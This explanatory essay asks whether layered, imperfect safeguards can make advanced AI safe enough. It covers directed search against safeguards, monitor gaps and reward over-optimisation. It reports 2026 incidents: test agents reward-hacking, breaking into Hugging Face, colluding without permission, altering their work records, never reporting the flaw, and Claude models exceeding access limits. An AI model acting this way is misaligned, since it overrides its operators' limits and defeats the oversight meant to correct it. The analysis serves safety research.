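# Can Imperfect, Probabilistic Safety Measures Suffice for Advanced AI?

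## What "safe enough" could mean, and who holds what

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, have long disagreed about how good safety measures have to be. Some think an AI much more capable than people would find and use any flaw in these measures, so only near-perfect safety is enough. Others think several imperfect measures, improved as AI systems improve, can bring the risk low enough. Companies currently train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and test models before release. Everyone agrees that each of these measures misses things.

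A safeguard's success rate means little until one knows how often people need the safeguard, what happens when it fails, and whether anyone can repair the damage. Suppose a chatbot has a filter against dangerous requests that works 99.9% of the time, and people use the chatbot a billion times a day. If every use tested the filter, it would fail a million times a day. If a failure means a rude reply, the company is embarrassed. If one failure in a million leads to a death, about one person dies each day. If any single failure could end civilisation, 99.9% is far too low, since even to limit failures to one a year, the filter could miss no more than one request in 365 billion. But for a safeguard that has to work only once, 99.9% means a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, which would be very good for a rocket launch.

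### Some terms

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, stresses that an aligned system follows the intention behind an instruction, not just its literal wording. If someone tells a coding assistant to make all the tests pass and it deletes the tests, it has obeyed the instruction but not done what the person intended.

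Superintelligence is AI that is much better than people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Problem* (2024) reserves the word for AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about such systems for many years. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last weeks or months, and a slow one years or longer. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is a feedback loop, in which AI that is good at AI research builds AI that is even better at it.

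A guarantee is a claim, proved from stated assumptions, that a specified harm cannot happen or has at most a stated probability. For instance, a programmer can prove that a piece of code never writes outside the memory set aside for it. The proof covers only that harm, and only while the chip behaves as assumed. A leaky measure is a safeguard known to fail in some cases, such as a seat belt or the chatbot's filter.

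### Three demands that people run together

Someone who says that AI safety "has to be perfect" may mean that an AI's goals must be perfect, that the probability of catastrophe must be extremely low, or that the first dangerous system must work without a retry. A system can meet any one of these demands without meeting the other two.

An AI could share its operators' goals exactly and still be wrong about the facts. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) includes in its list of failures a 1983 incident in which a Soviet early-warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening. Better goals would not have prevented the false alarm, because the error was in detection. An AI with perfect goals that made the same error could help start a war.

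The risk of catastrophe can be extremely low, however, even when a model's goals are plainly off. Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025, had a habit of "hacking test cases", meaning that it got its code past the checks without doing the job properly. But the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic could train the next one differently.

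Succeeding on the first try is another standard, and a risky project can meet it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, mentions the moon landing as a complex thing that people got right the first time. The risk was higher than any airline would accept for its passengers. An AI with somewhat skewed goals and a one-in-five chance of causing disaster when its makers switch it on would also get through its first trial four times in five.

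Carlsmith's examples also show that having no retry doesn't make failure likely, though the phrase "first critical try" tends to blend the two ideas. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water is poisoned they will die and can't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poisoning is so improbable. A small experiment near a supervolcano has the same structure, with the whole species at stake, and it may also be perfectly reasonable. The lack of a second chance becomes alarming when there is some independent reason to expect failure. For AI, Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry is that people may be unable to learn enough from safer, lower-stakes systems beforehand. Someone can dispute that claim while granting that there will be no retry.

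The word "first" can also mislead because, as Carlsmith notes, getting through the first critical try may only lead to others, with more powerful systems. A risk that looks tolerable for one system can be far too high for a policy of building many. If each of fifty systems carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

### The main positions

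Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and the best-known pessimist in the field, would accept a large risk of catastrophe, though readers often think he demands perfection. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of arguments that MIRI later republished, he writes that he would take a powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that could carry out some "pivotal" engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A pivotal task is one that stops anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. He says he is not talking about "provable" alignment, total alignment with exact human values, or absolute certainty that an AI will not kill everyone. He counts alignment as solved if there are "any survivors", and adds that anyone who got as far as making universal death less than roughly certain could probably get the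 chance under 5% with only slightly more effort.

Yudkowsky does insist that humanity won't get a second try. He grants that human science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited attempts, and thinks that with a textbook from a century ahead, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claims that the first attempt at a lethal level of ability will come before anyone has such knowledge. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, makes the same point with the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe launched in 1992. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, test chambers on Earth and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it still lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The mission couldn't be retried, though humanity could launch other probes because losing one kills nobody.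 Yudkowsky fears that a failed attempt at superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. In the same essay, he denies ever having asked for safety from theory alone, and says that mathematics cannot, even in principle, prove an AI safe.

Yudkowsky and the MIRI researcher Nate Soares also wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On a page of its online supplement titled *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they answer "No". They accept that a designer who really understood the work could build an AI with some tolerance for error and get an excellent outcome. But they still expect partial alignment to be catastrophic, because an AI may act nicely 95% of the time now, for all sorts of reasons, without being 95% of the way to a good future once it is powerful. They say that this does not depend on whether progress is fast or slow. Clara Collier disputes that in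 a reply to the post *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She thinks the book's scenario needs a radical discontinuity, a large jump in ability between one AI and the next.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to asking for perfection. He and Spellchecker argue in a paper that an AI's safety mechanisms must stop every attack, and that this standard is unachievable. Proponents of layered safeguards, or defence in depth, hold that developers can combine several imperfect measures so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once.

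Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gives the clearest statement of the incremental view. Early in 2025 he was nervous because companies were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and several models trained this way lied, cheated on tests or were willing to resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measures alignment mainly by automated auditing, in which one AI tries to draw the model under test into misbehaving and another judges the result. The first AI sets up a tempting situation, such as one where the model can avoid imminent shutdown only by harming people. Each of Anthropic's main releases in the second half of 2025 did better in these audits than the one before. Leike credits simple changes to the training data and rewards, after which the blackmail type of misbehaviour fell to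 essentially zero in the audits.

Leike therefore argues that people only have to build an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. That AI can then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. He argues that it would come out of many small improvements to existing models, so developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with the models.

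The evidence does not cover the whole strategy. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, although he judges this effect to be minor in Anthropic's models. More important, all the results come from models whose work people can still read and check. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", says that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved, and warns that automated research could speed up progress until there is too little time. By September 2026 that last worry had become more prominent. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote, as Singh reports, that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. A step-by-step approach needs safeguards to keep up with each gain in capability, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains whenever they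 cannot, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026).

Some researchers are more relaxed than Leike, and others are stricter. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times, learn from it and still be fine. The same article reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor, believes safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

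Dalrymple's estimate is already close to the 5% risk that Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, described as easy to reach after a bare success, so the two disagree mostly about the size of the danger. Russell would immediately reject a 5% risk. Yampolskiy, who told Info-Tech Research Group that the chances of building a "perpetual safety machine" are close to zero, combines a pessimistic forecast with a strict standard. Yudkowsky is also pessimistic but sets a looser standard, a difference that the phrase "near-perfect safety" obscures.

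### The chain of premises

The argument that only near-perfect safety is acceptable can draw on all of the following claims, but someone can accept several of them and still think that imperfect measures are good enough.

1. A hostile user, or the AI itself, searches for the cases in which a safeguard fails, and so finds gaps that ordinary use would almost never touch.
2. A small error in the goal of a very capable AI leads to a large loss.
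3. Leaky safeguards tend to fail together, so that adding more of them helps much less than their separate failure rates suggest.
4. People get only one chance, either because takeoff is fast or for reasons that would hold in a slow one too.
5. AIs that help to build their successors pass on their errors and make them worse.
6. Neither mathematical proof nor testing can show in advance that the remaining risk is low enough.
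7. The highest risk of catastrophe that anyone should accept is lower than leaky measures can reach, whatever standards developers and governments apply now.

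## Why a small gap matters more when something is searching for it

If a safeguard fails in one case in a million, people who come across its gaps only by accident will rarely find one. Those who demand near-perfect safety worry that a capable AI would go looking. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every safeguard has gaps.
2. A capable system that has a reason to get past a safeguard searches for its gaps.
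3. The more capable the system, the rarer the gaps it can find.
4. One success can be enough to cause the harm.
5. Therefore a low failure rate in ordinary use is poor evidence that a safeguard will hold against such a system.

Few people dispute that a small gap matters more when humans are searching for it. People who want forbidden help from a chatbot try one wording after another and share whatever works. The disagreement is over whether the AI itself would search for gaps in the measures its makers use to control it.

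### Armstrong's dam

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compares the conventional view of alignment to a dam, with the AI's power as the water behind it. A mediocre wall will do while the water is low, but as the water rises, it gets through any crack and may eventually come over the top.

Armstrong's argument starts with an alignment method A that works in an environment E. The environment includes the AI's knowledge and abilities as well as its physical surroundings, so it changes whenever the AI becomes more capable. At some point the AI reaches an environment E′ in which A no longer constrains it. The developers may have a better method, A′, that works in E′, but unless A′ is almost perfect, there is probably a further environment E″ in which it fails too.

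On the conventional view, Armstrong writes, using two imperfect methods at once ("belt and braces") doesn't work. For example, an AI's goal might capture part of what makes human life go well but leave out key elements, and its makers might also keep it in a box, where it can only exchange text with people. Together, the two measures would constrain the AI hardly more than either would alone, because most AIs smart enough to exploit the goal and break out of the box could also get around the combination. If so, there is no point in developing imperfect methods, since nobody can combine them into an almost perfect one.

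Armstrong describes this view to contrast it with his own. He prefers methods that manage the change from one environment to the next, so that the AI's alignment is updated along with its abilities, and he thinks imperfect methods of this kind can be useful and can add up. His example combines two moral rules: a benefit counts double if two beings enjoy it instead of one, and a human's happiness is worth ten times a dog's. Together, the rules show that the happiness of two humans outweighs nineteen times that happiness for a dog, by 20 to 19, which neither rule could settle alone.

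The belt-and-braces claim is weaker than it looks, even on its own terms. People add a second safeguard to stop AIs that can exploit the goal or break out of the box, but not both. An AI that can do both can defeat the pair, but the claim has force only if few AIs can do just one. That would be true if every kind of escape depended on a single general ability, but not if the safeguards had unrelated weaknesses. We would have to measure how often real safeguards fail together.

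The dam analogy also implies that an AI will always try to get past its safeguards, just as water presses on a wall whatever anybody does. An AI will try only if something gives it a reason to.

### Random tries and directed search

Suppose one input in a million defeats a safeguard. If tries are random and independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 0.1% for 1,000 tries, 63% for a million, and 99.995% for ten million. An AI running ten million copies at once could make that many tries without knowing how the safeguard works.

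A directed search needs far fewer tries than a blind one. A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations. A thief who works through them blindly will need about half a million tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most sixty tries. But a passer-by who spins the dials once has the same one-in-a-million chance of opening the lock whether or not the dials click, so the owner couldn't detect this weakness by counting accidental openings.

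The thief's advantage comes from hearing the clicks. If a safeguard reveals nothing when it blocks an attempt, even a brilliant attacker has to guess, at least until they learn about it some other way. Cleverness also doesn't help if there is no gap to find. For example, nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that every safeguard has gaps, which is a fair assumption for systems as complicated as today's AI models and the computers they run on.

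These figures also assume that nobody notices the failed tries. Suppose instead that each failed try has a 1% chance of alerting the operators, who then shut the system down. A system that tries at random would have only about a one-in-10,000 chance of ever getting through (0.000001 divided by 0.010001), however long it keeps going. But if a directed search raises the chance of success to 1% per try, the chance of ever getting through rises to about 50%, so monitoring protects much less against skilled search than against blind search.

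### The security mindset

Computer security engineers have always had to design for opponents who search for weaknesses. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier says that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a "security mindset" think about how to make them fail. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier linked to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier realized that he could paint it on somebody else's valuables instead and then call the police.

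Yudkowsky applied this way of thinking to AI in *AI safety mindset*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference site he co-founded. He points out that a bridge engineer has to find a design that stands up, while a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every attack an opponent could think of. Having to withstand every attack makes it harder to succeed and also harder to know that one has succeeded, because the failure of every attack so far is only probabilistic evidence about the next one.

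Designers are bad at imagining opponents that search for gaps. An amateur who invents an encryption scheme pictures an attacker looking at the scrambled output and giving up. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they picture an AI sitting helplessly in a sealed-off computer. To avoid it, he asked what he would do if he were locked in there and refused to give up.

Adding parts to a design isn't a reliable fix either. Germany's Enigma cipher machine scrambled letters with a set of wheels, and in 1926 its makers added another wheel that sent each letter back through the others. The change, which looked like extra protection, meant that the machine could never encode a letter as itself, and this was extremely useful to the codebreakers.

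People with a security mindset also repair flaws that seem harmless. Yudkowsky's entry quotes a story about companies that sent emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, because they assumed replies would do no harm. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, including bank details and information about military bases in Iraq. Yudkowsky wants AI designers to treat odd failures the same way, because one may be a sign that the whole method is wrong, and a very capable AI might expose the fault in a way that nobody foresaw. The advice is easier to follow in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually trace a crash to a piece of code and fix it. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a language model with billions of learned numbers.

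An AI doesn't have to be malicious or malfunctioning for any of this to apply. Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that tries to get as much reward as possible through a reward channel. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the programmers would control the channel and use it to train the agent to behave as they liked. His student Nick Hay and others pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel than by obeying the programmers.

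Yampolskiy and Spellchecker draw the strictest conclusion from the comparison with computer security. When an ordinary security system fails, the damage is usually tolerable, because thieves may get only part of the data and the defenders can do better next time. Cybersecurity experts therefore aim to reduce the number of successful attacks. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that with a superintelligence the number has to be zero, because one failure may be final and no failure is partial.

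Yampolskiy and Spellchecker support their view that nobody can reach zero risk of failure with what they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security, which holds that every security system eventually fails. They generalise from picked locks, forged signatures and prison escapes, and nothing could refute the claim, since they tell anyone whose system has not failed to "just wait longer". In practice, the time until failure matters. A safe that resists a burglar for half an hour is good enough if the police arrive in ten minutes. Similarly, a safeguard on an AI has to hold for as long as people use the AI and the AI has a reason to attack, and it is reasonable to require a very high probability that no attack succeeds in that time. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that the best anyone will achieve is a "probabilistically safe system".

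### Does the AI have to be an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5% in 2023, thinks computer security is the wrong model for the central part of the problem, training an AI to have good values. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, it will soon block almost none, because the attackers adapt. But he considers a training method that gives an AI decent values 99% of the time very close to a full solution, because nothing in the training process adapts to defeat it.

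Pope accepts that a model faces adversaries once a company releases it, but says they are its users. Users try to trick ChatGPT into breaking OpenAI's rules, and clever ones often succeed. ChatGPT itself doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it misbehave.

He also denies that good values have to survive every possible attack. Extreme pain or starvation could make any person act badly, however moral, but nobody concludes that all humans are misaligned. Pope cares about whether a person or an AI moves towards or away from situations that would break its values. Decent people take steps to avoid being tortured into doing wrong. An AI that knew its own weak spots and wanted to keep its values could do the same, and Pope thinks it is far easier to build such an AI than one with no weak spots.

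Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also compare AI to humans, but reach the opposite conclusion. They point out that after thousands of years of education, law, religion and punishment, people still lie, steal and kill, usually in proportion to what they can get away with, and that powerful dictators are the worst. Both observations are true. Most people don't constantly look for ways around the law, which is why societies can live with imperfect locks and a small police force. But the few who do and also have great power have caused enormous harm. The human comparison therefore supports Pope's view for AIs of about human ability, but is less reassuring for much more powerful ones.

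A critic can accept that the training algorithm has no intentions and still object that training is a search. The algorithm searches for a version of the model that scores well, and a version that games the score may do as well as one that does the job. If the developers choose the score badly, they can end up with an AI that exploits gaps, even though nobody planned this. Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would create a real adversary, the misaligned AI, but denies that this possibility makes the training process adversarial beforehand.

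Pope and Yudkowsky therefore both want an AI that doesn't search for gaps at all. Pope says that researchers should avoid creating hostile intelligences instead of trying to build something airtight against them, and adds that Yudkowsky would agree. Yudkowsky does write in his Arbital entry that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but he calls that a large "if". They disagree about how easily training can produce such an AI. If Pope is right, a leaky safeguard around a well-trained AI still has the hard job of stopping accidents and human attackers, but it doesn't have to stop the AI.

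### The incidents of 2026

When Pope made his case, models could do little on their own. By 2026 companies were running many agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), and some of these searched for ways around their restrictions.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with help from a researcher at another group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and around 700 of those joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible. They seem to have attacked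 mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass anyway.

The agents used what they learned about the scoring to guide their tries, as the thief uses the clicks. According to Greenblatt (2026), a short summary under the same title, they had a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They spent the following days on a further check that they expected to face, although the investigators believe OpenAI had never put it in place. Their tries also weren't independent, because what one agent discovered was soon available to hundreds of others. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. An estimate that treated each agent as a separate attacker would have been far too low.

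The evidence suggests that the agents wanted to pass the test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they often recognised that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, and most carried on. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its access. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents tried to conceal their actions because they thought the scorer would read the records, though people often take concealment as a sign that an AI is hostile.

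Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was still alarmed. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The same article reports that the team had so much material to read that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hack. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught any.

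Anthropic's incidents were smaller. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning, tending to dismiss signs that their surroundings were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

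The same assessment shows how little people can learn from an overall failure rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs, or roughly one run in 69 million. It then built a simulated exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. In most of the 481 million transcripts, a model had either no reason to exceed its limits or no means of doing so. Its behaviour in them was therefore poor evidence of what it would do when it had both.

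Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic found one of the incidents, from January, only in August, because an earlier scan had missed the relevant transcripts. A monitor that detects misbehaviour after seven months doesn't limit the number of tries as the earlier calculation assumed. Anthropic has since tested newer monitors on the three main incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but another kind that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case.

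Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases that the company considers much less severe, with minimal effects on the outside world. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most were examples of persistence, in which Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some were mistakes, such as when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

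The October cases are mild, but in one respect they are better evidence for the search premise than the break-ins. Some of them arose in work that had nothing to do with hacking, such as a calculation with a university's public analysis tool, and the model started searching because its task was blocked. In a hacking exercise, a model has instructions to look for weaknesses, so one could say that it merely looked in the wrong place. Anthropic itself thinks that the September behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

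None of this is evidence that the models wanted power or wished anyone harm. Several of them changed course in response to new information. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Another model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, although reruns suggest that this was partly luck. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, but an AI set on doing damage would have had no reason to stop even then.

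Pope can therefore cite the lack of hostile goals, and Yudkowsky can reply that the agent searched for a gap anyway. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know what causes the searching and whether training can remove it. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to establish the motives behind them, how training produced those motives, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases by May 2026 in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

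If Pope is right, developers should be able to find and change whatever in training encourages a model to push past limits, and the behaviour should then fade even in situations they never trained on. It should also keep fading as models become more capable. If computer security is the better analogy, training will suppress the behaviour in familiar situations, and more capable models will find gaps in unfamiliar ones.

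The early results are mixed. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but additional alignment training reduced it on a test kept separate from training. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in the simulated exercises about 30% of the time, which is down from 80% but still very high. The 30% rate is also hard to interpret, because these models misbehaved only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

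Pope's criterion is whether an AI moves towards the things that break its values or away from them. An AI that moved away would tell its operators about a gap instead of using it, so another test is whether AIs report the gaps they find. Among the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were communicating without permission, the investigators found only a handful that considered alerting the company, and none that did.

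## When a small error in an AI's goal becomes a large loss

An AI can also do harm without getting past any safeguard if its goal differs from the one its makers intended. OpenAI wanted its test scores to reflect skill, but for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, raising the score by cheating was just as good as raising it through skill.

### Goodhart's law

A score like this is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. According to Goodhart's law (named after the British economist Charles Goodhart), a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Exam results, for example, are a fair guide to how well teachers teach. If a school starts paying teachers by results, some will drill their pupils in exam technique, and the results will become a worse guide.

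AI developers depend on proxies because nobody can write down everything people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the unusual answers that training selects for.

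*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model that can answer a question in three ways. Before training, it gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so average quality is 0.743. The third answer earns the highest reward because the reward model overrates one of its superficial features. The reward still looks useful before training, because it ranks the first answer above the second and the third rarely comes up. But a model that always chooses the answer with the highest reward will give the third every time, and average quality will fall to 0.4.

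Calling a loss catastrophic requires a point of comparison. Theorists usually use the best possible result, which makes every imperfection count as a loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points. The first is how good things would be if nobody deployed the AI, and the second is how good they would be in a world that had nothing to do with human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves its owner slightly below the first level. In a catastrophe, the AI pushes the world most of the way down to the second, undoing what people have built up.

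### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete goal leads to a very large loss. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers some but not all of these attributes, and the robot increases the proxy as far as it can.

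Suppose a town has 100 units of water and uses 20 for crops and 80 for drinking. It tells an AI to increase the water for crops but forgets to mention drinking. The table shows how well off the town is as the AI moves water from drinking to crops. In the third column, people need both kinds of water, so the value is the product of the two amounts. In the fourth, one kind can partly replace the other, so the value is the sum of their square roots.

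| Water for crops | Water for drinking | Value if people need both | Value if one can partly replace the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The AI helps at first, whichever column is right. If the town stopped it halfway, everybody would be pleased. But the proxy keeps rising after the value starts to fall, and a town that needs both kinds of water ends up with nothing. In the fourth column, the town ends up about a quarter worse off than it started, which is bad but survivable.

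Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem has two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough to do serious damage. When both hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes the proxy covers or how the robot optimises it. The second condition also shows how a crude safeguard can help. If the law reserved 10 units of water for drinking, the town in the third column would end at 900 instead of zero.

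This theorem is about omissions, but a goal can be wrong in milder ways. Suppose the town includes drinking water in the goal but gives crops slightly too much weight, so the AI chooses a 60–40 split. The value is then 2,400, only 4% below the best possible and well above the 1,600 the town had without the AI.

Errors of weight can still cause large losses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses what happens when a proxy gives even a small reward for a step on the way to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 turns before it can try again, so it averages roughly 0.1 points a turn. If the designers also give it 5 points for every turn it spends at the intermediate step, it will do best by staying there forever. Similarly, an AI meant to raise money and build a hospital might keep raising money and never build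 it if it gets a little credit for the money itself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work under certain conditions. The first is to make the AI keep every attribute its goal omits unchanged. If the AI can't change the supply of drinking water, any gain for the crops is a real gain, but the AI can then use only water that was going to waste. They admit this is hard in practice, because the AI would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

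The second remedy is to keep updating the proxy. If the person can assume nothing about the robot, this fails, because the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first review, and the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. At each review, the person builds the proxy from the attributes for which extra resources would currently do the most good. In the example, the town would start with crops and stop the AI at 50–50. It can easily do so if the AI moves 5 units between reviews, but if the AI moves 80, the drinking water will be gone by the first review. The remedy also requires that the robot doesn't stop people from changing its goal. In the model, using both remedies together leads to the best possible state.

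### Errors at the extremes

A proxy can cover everything people value and still get some cases wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the sum of true quality and an error. In this model, the effect of selecting very strongly for a high score depends on how common huge errors are.

Some quantities, such as human height, have light tails, which means that extreme values are extraordinarily rare. Nobody is five metres tall, for example. Wealth has heavy tails, and a few people are thousands of times richer than the average.

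Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 10 will then have, on average, a quality of 5 and an error of 5. Only half of the apparent gain is real, but stronger selection still produces better answers.

If the error instead has a heavy tail, it might exceed 10 once in a thousand answers, 100 once in a million, and so on. Quality still follows the bell curve and exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³ answers, so almost every answer that scores above 10 is an ordinary answer with a huge error. As the required score rises, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the average for all answers.

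Developers usually try to limit such problems by penalising the model for straying from its original behaviour, which they measure with KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable when the tail is heavy, because a model can raise its average score a great deal by very rarely giving a vastly overrated answer. With the heavy tail above, giving an answer that scores a million once in 100,000 times raises the average by 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. For comparison, always picking the best of 8,192 answers gives a divergence of about 8.

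The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title overstates the result, which is that the model ends up doing no better than it did before optimisation. The outcome is worse than that only if the errors favour things that are actually harmful.

The proof of the reassuring result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption. They show that if a reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, and those errors vary more widely than quality does, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers even though every tail is light.

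Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, and most of the results looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for text that the reward models overrated found nothing dramatic. A language model that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a divergence of more than 13, which is a very small gain for so large a divergence. But earlier experiments had already shown over-optimisation of reward models, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the usual cause is a link between error and low quality. They add that future rewards may have heavier tails, as stock market profits do. If a developer caps a trading agent's reward to avoid the problem, the agent will ignore enormous losses.

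### Measurements of over-optimisation

In the classic 2022 experiments, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much additional data would delay the fall. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the largest gain in gold reward. This gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same pattern held when they added noise that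 reversed about a third of the preferences.

This growth is very slow. In the idealised formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion. Aouad and colleagues also prove that the sensible amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the data. Developers can use the result to decide when to stop optimising, but it is less help in judging how bad it would be to go too far, because the experiment measured the maximum gain and not how far the gain falls after that point.

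Regular updates also help in practice. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation appears across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it down, but by less each time.

These experiments are good evidence that optimising an imperfect proxy too hard makes things worse. But the loss in all of them was a lower score for some text, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the loss could be catastrophic.

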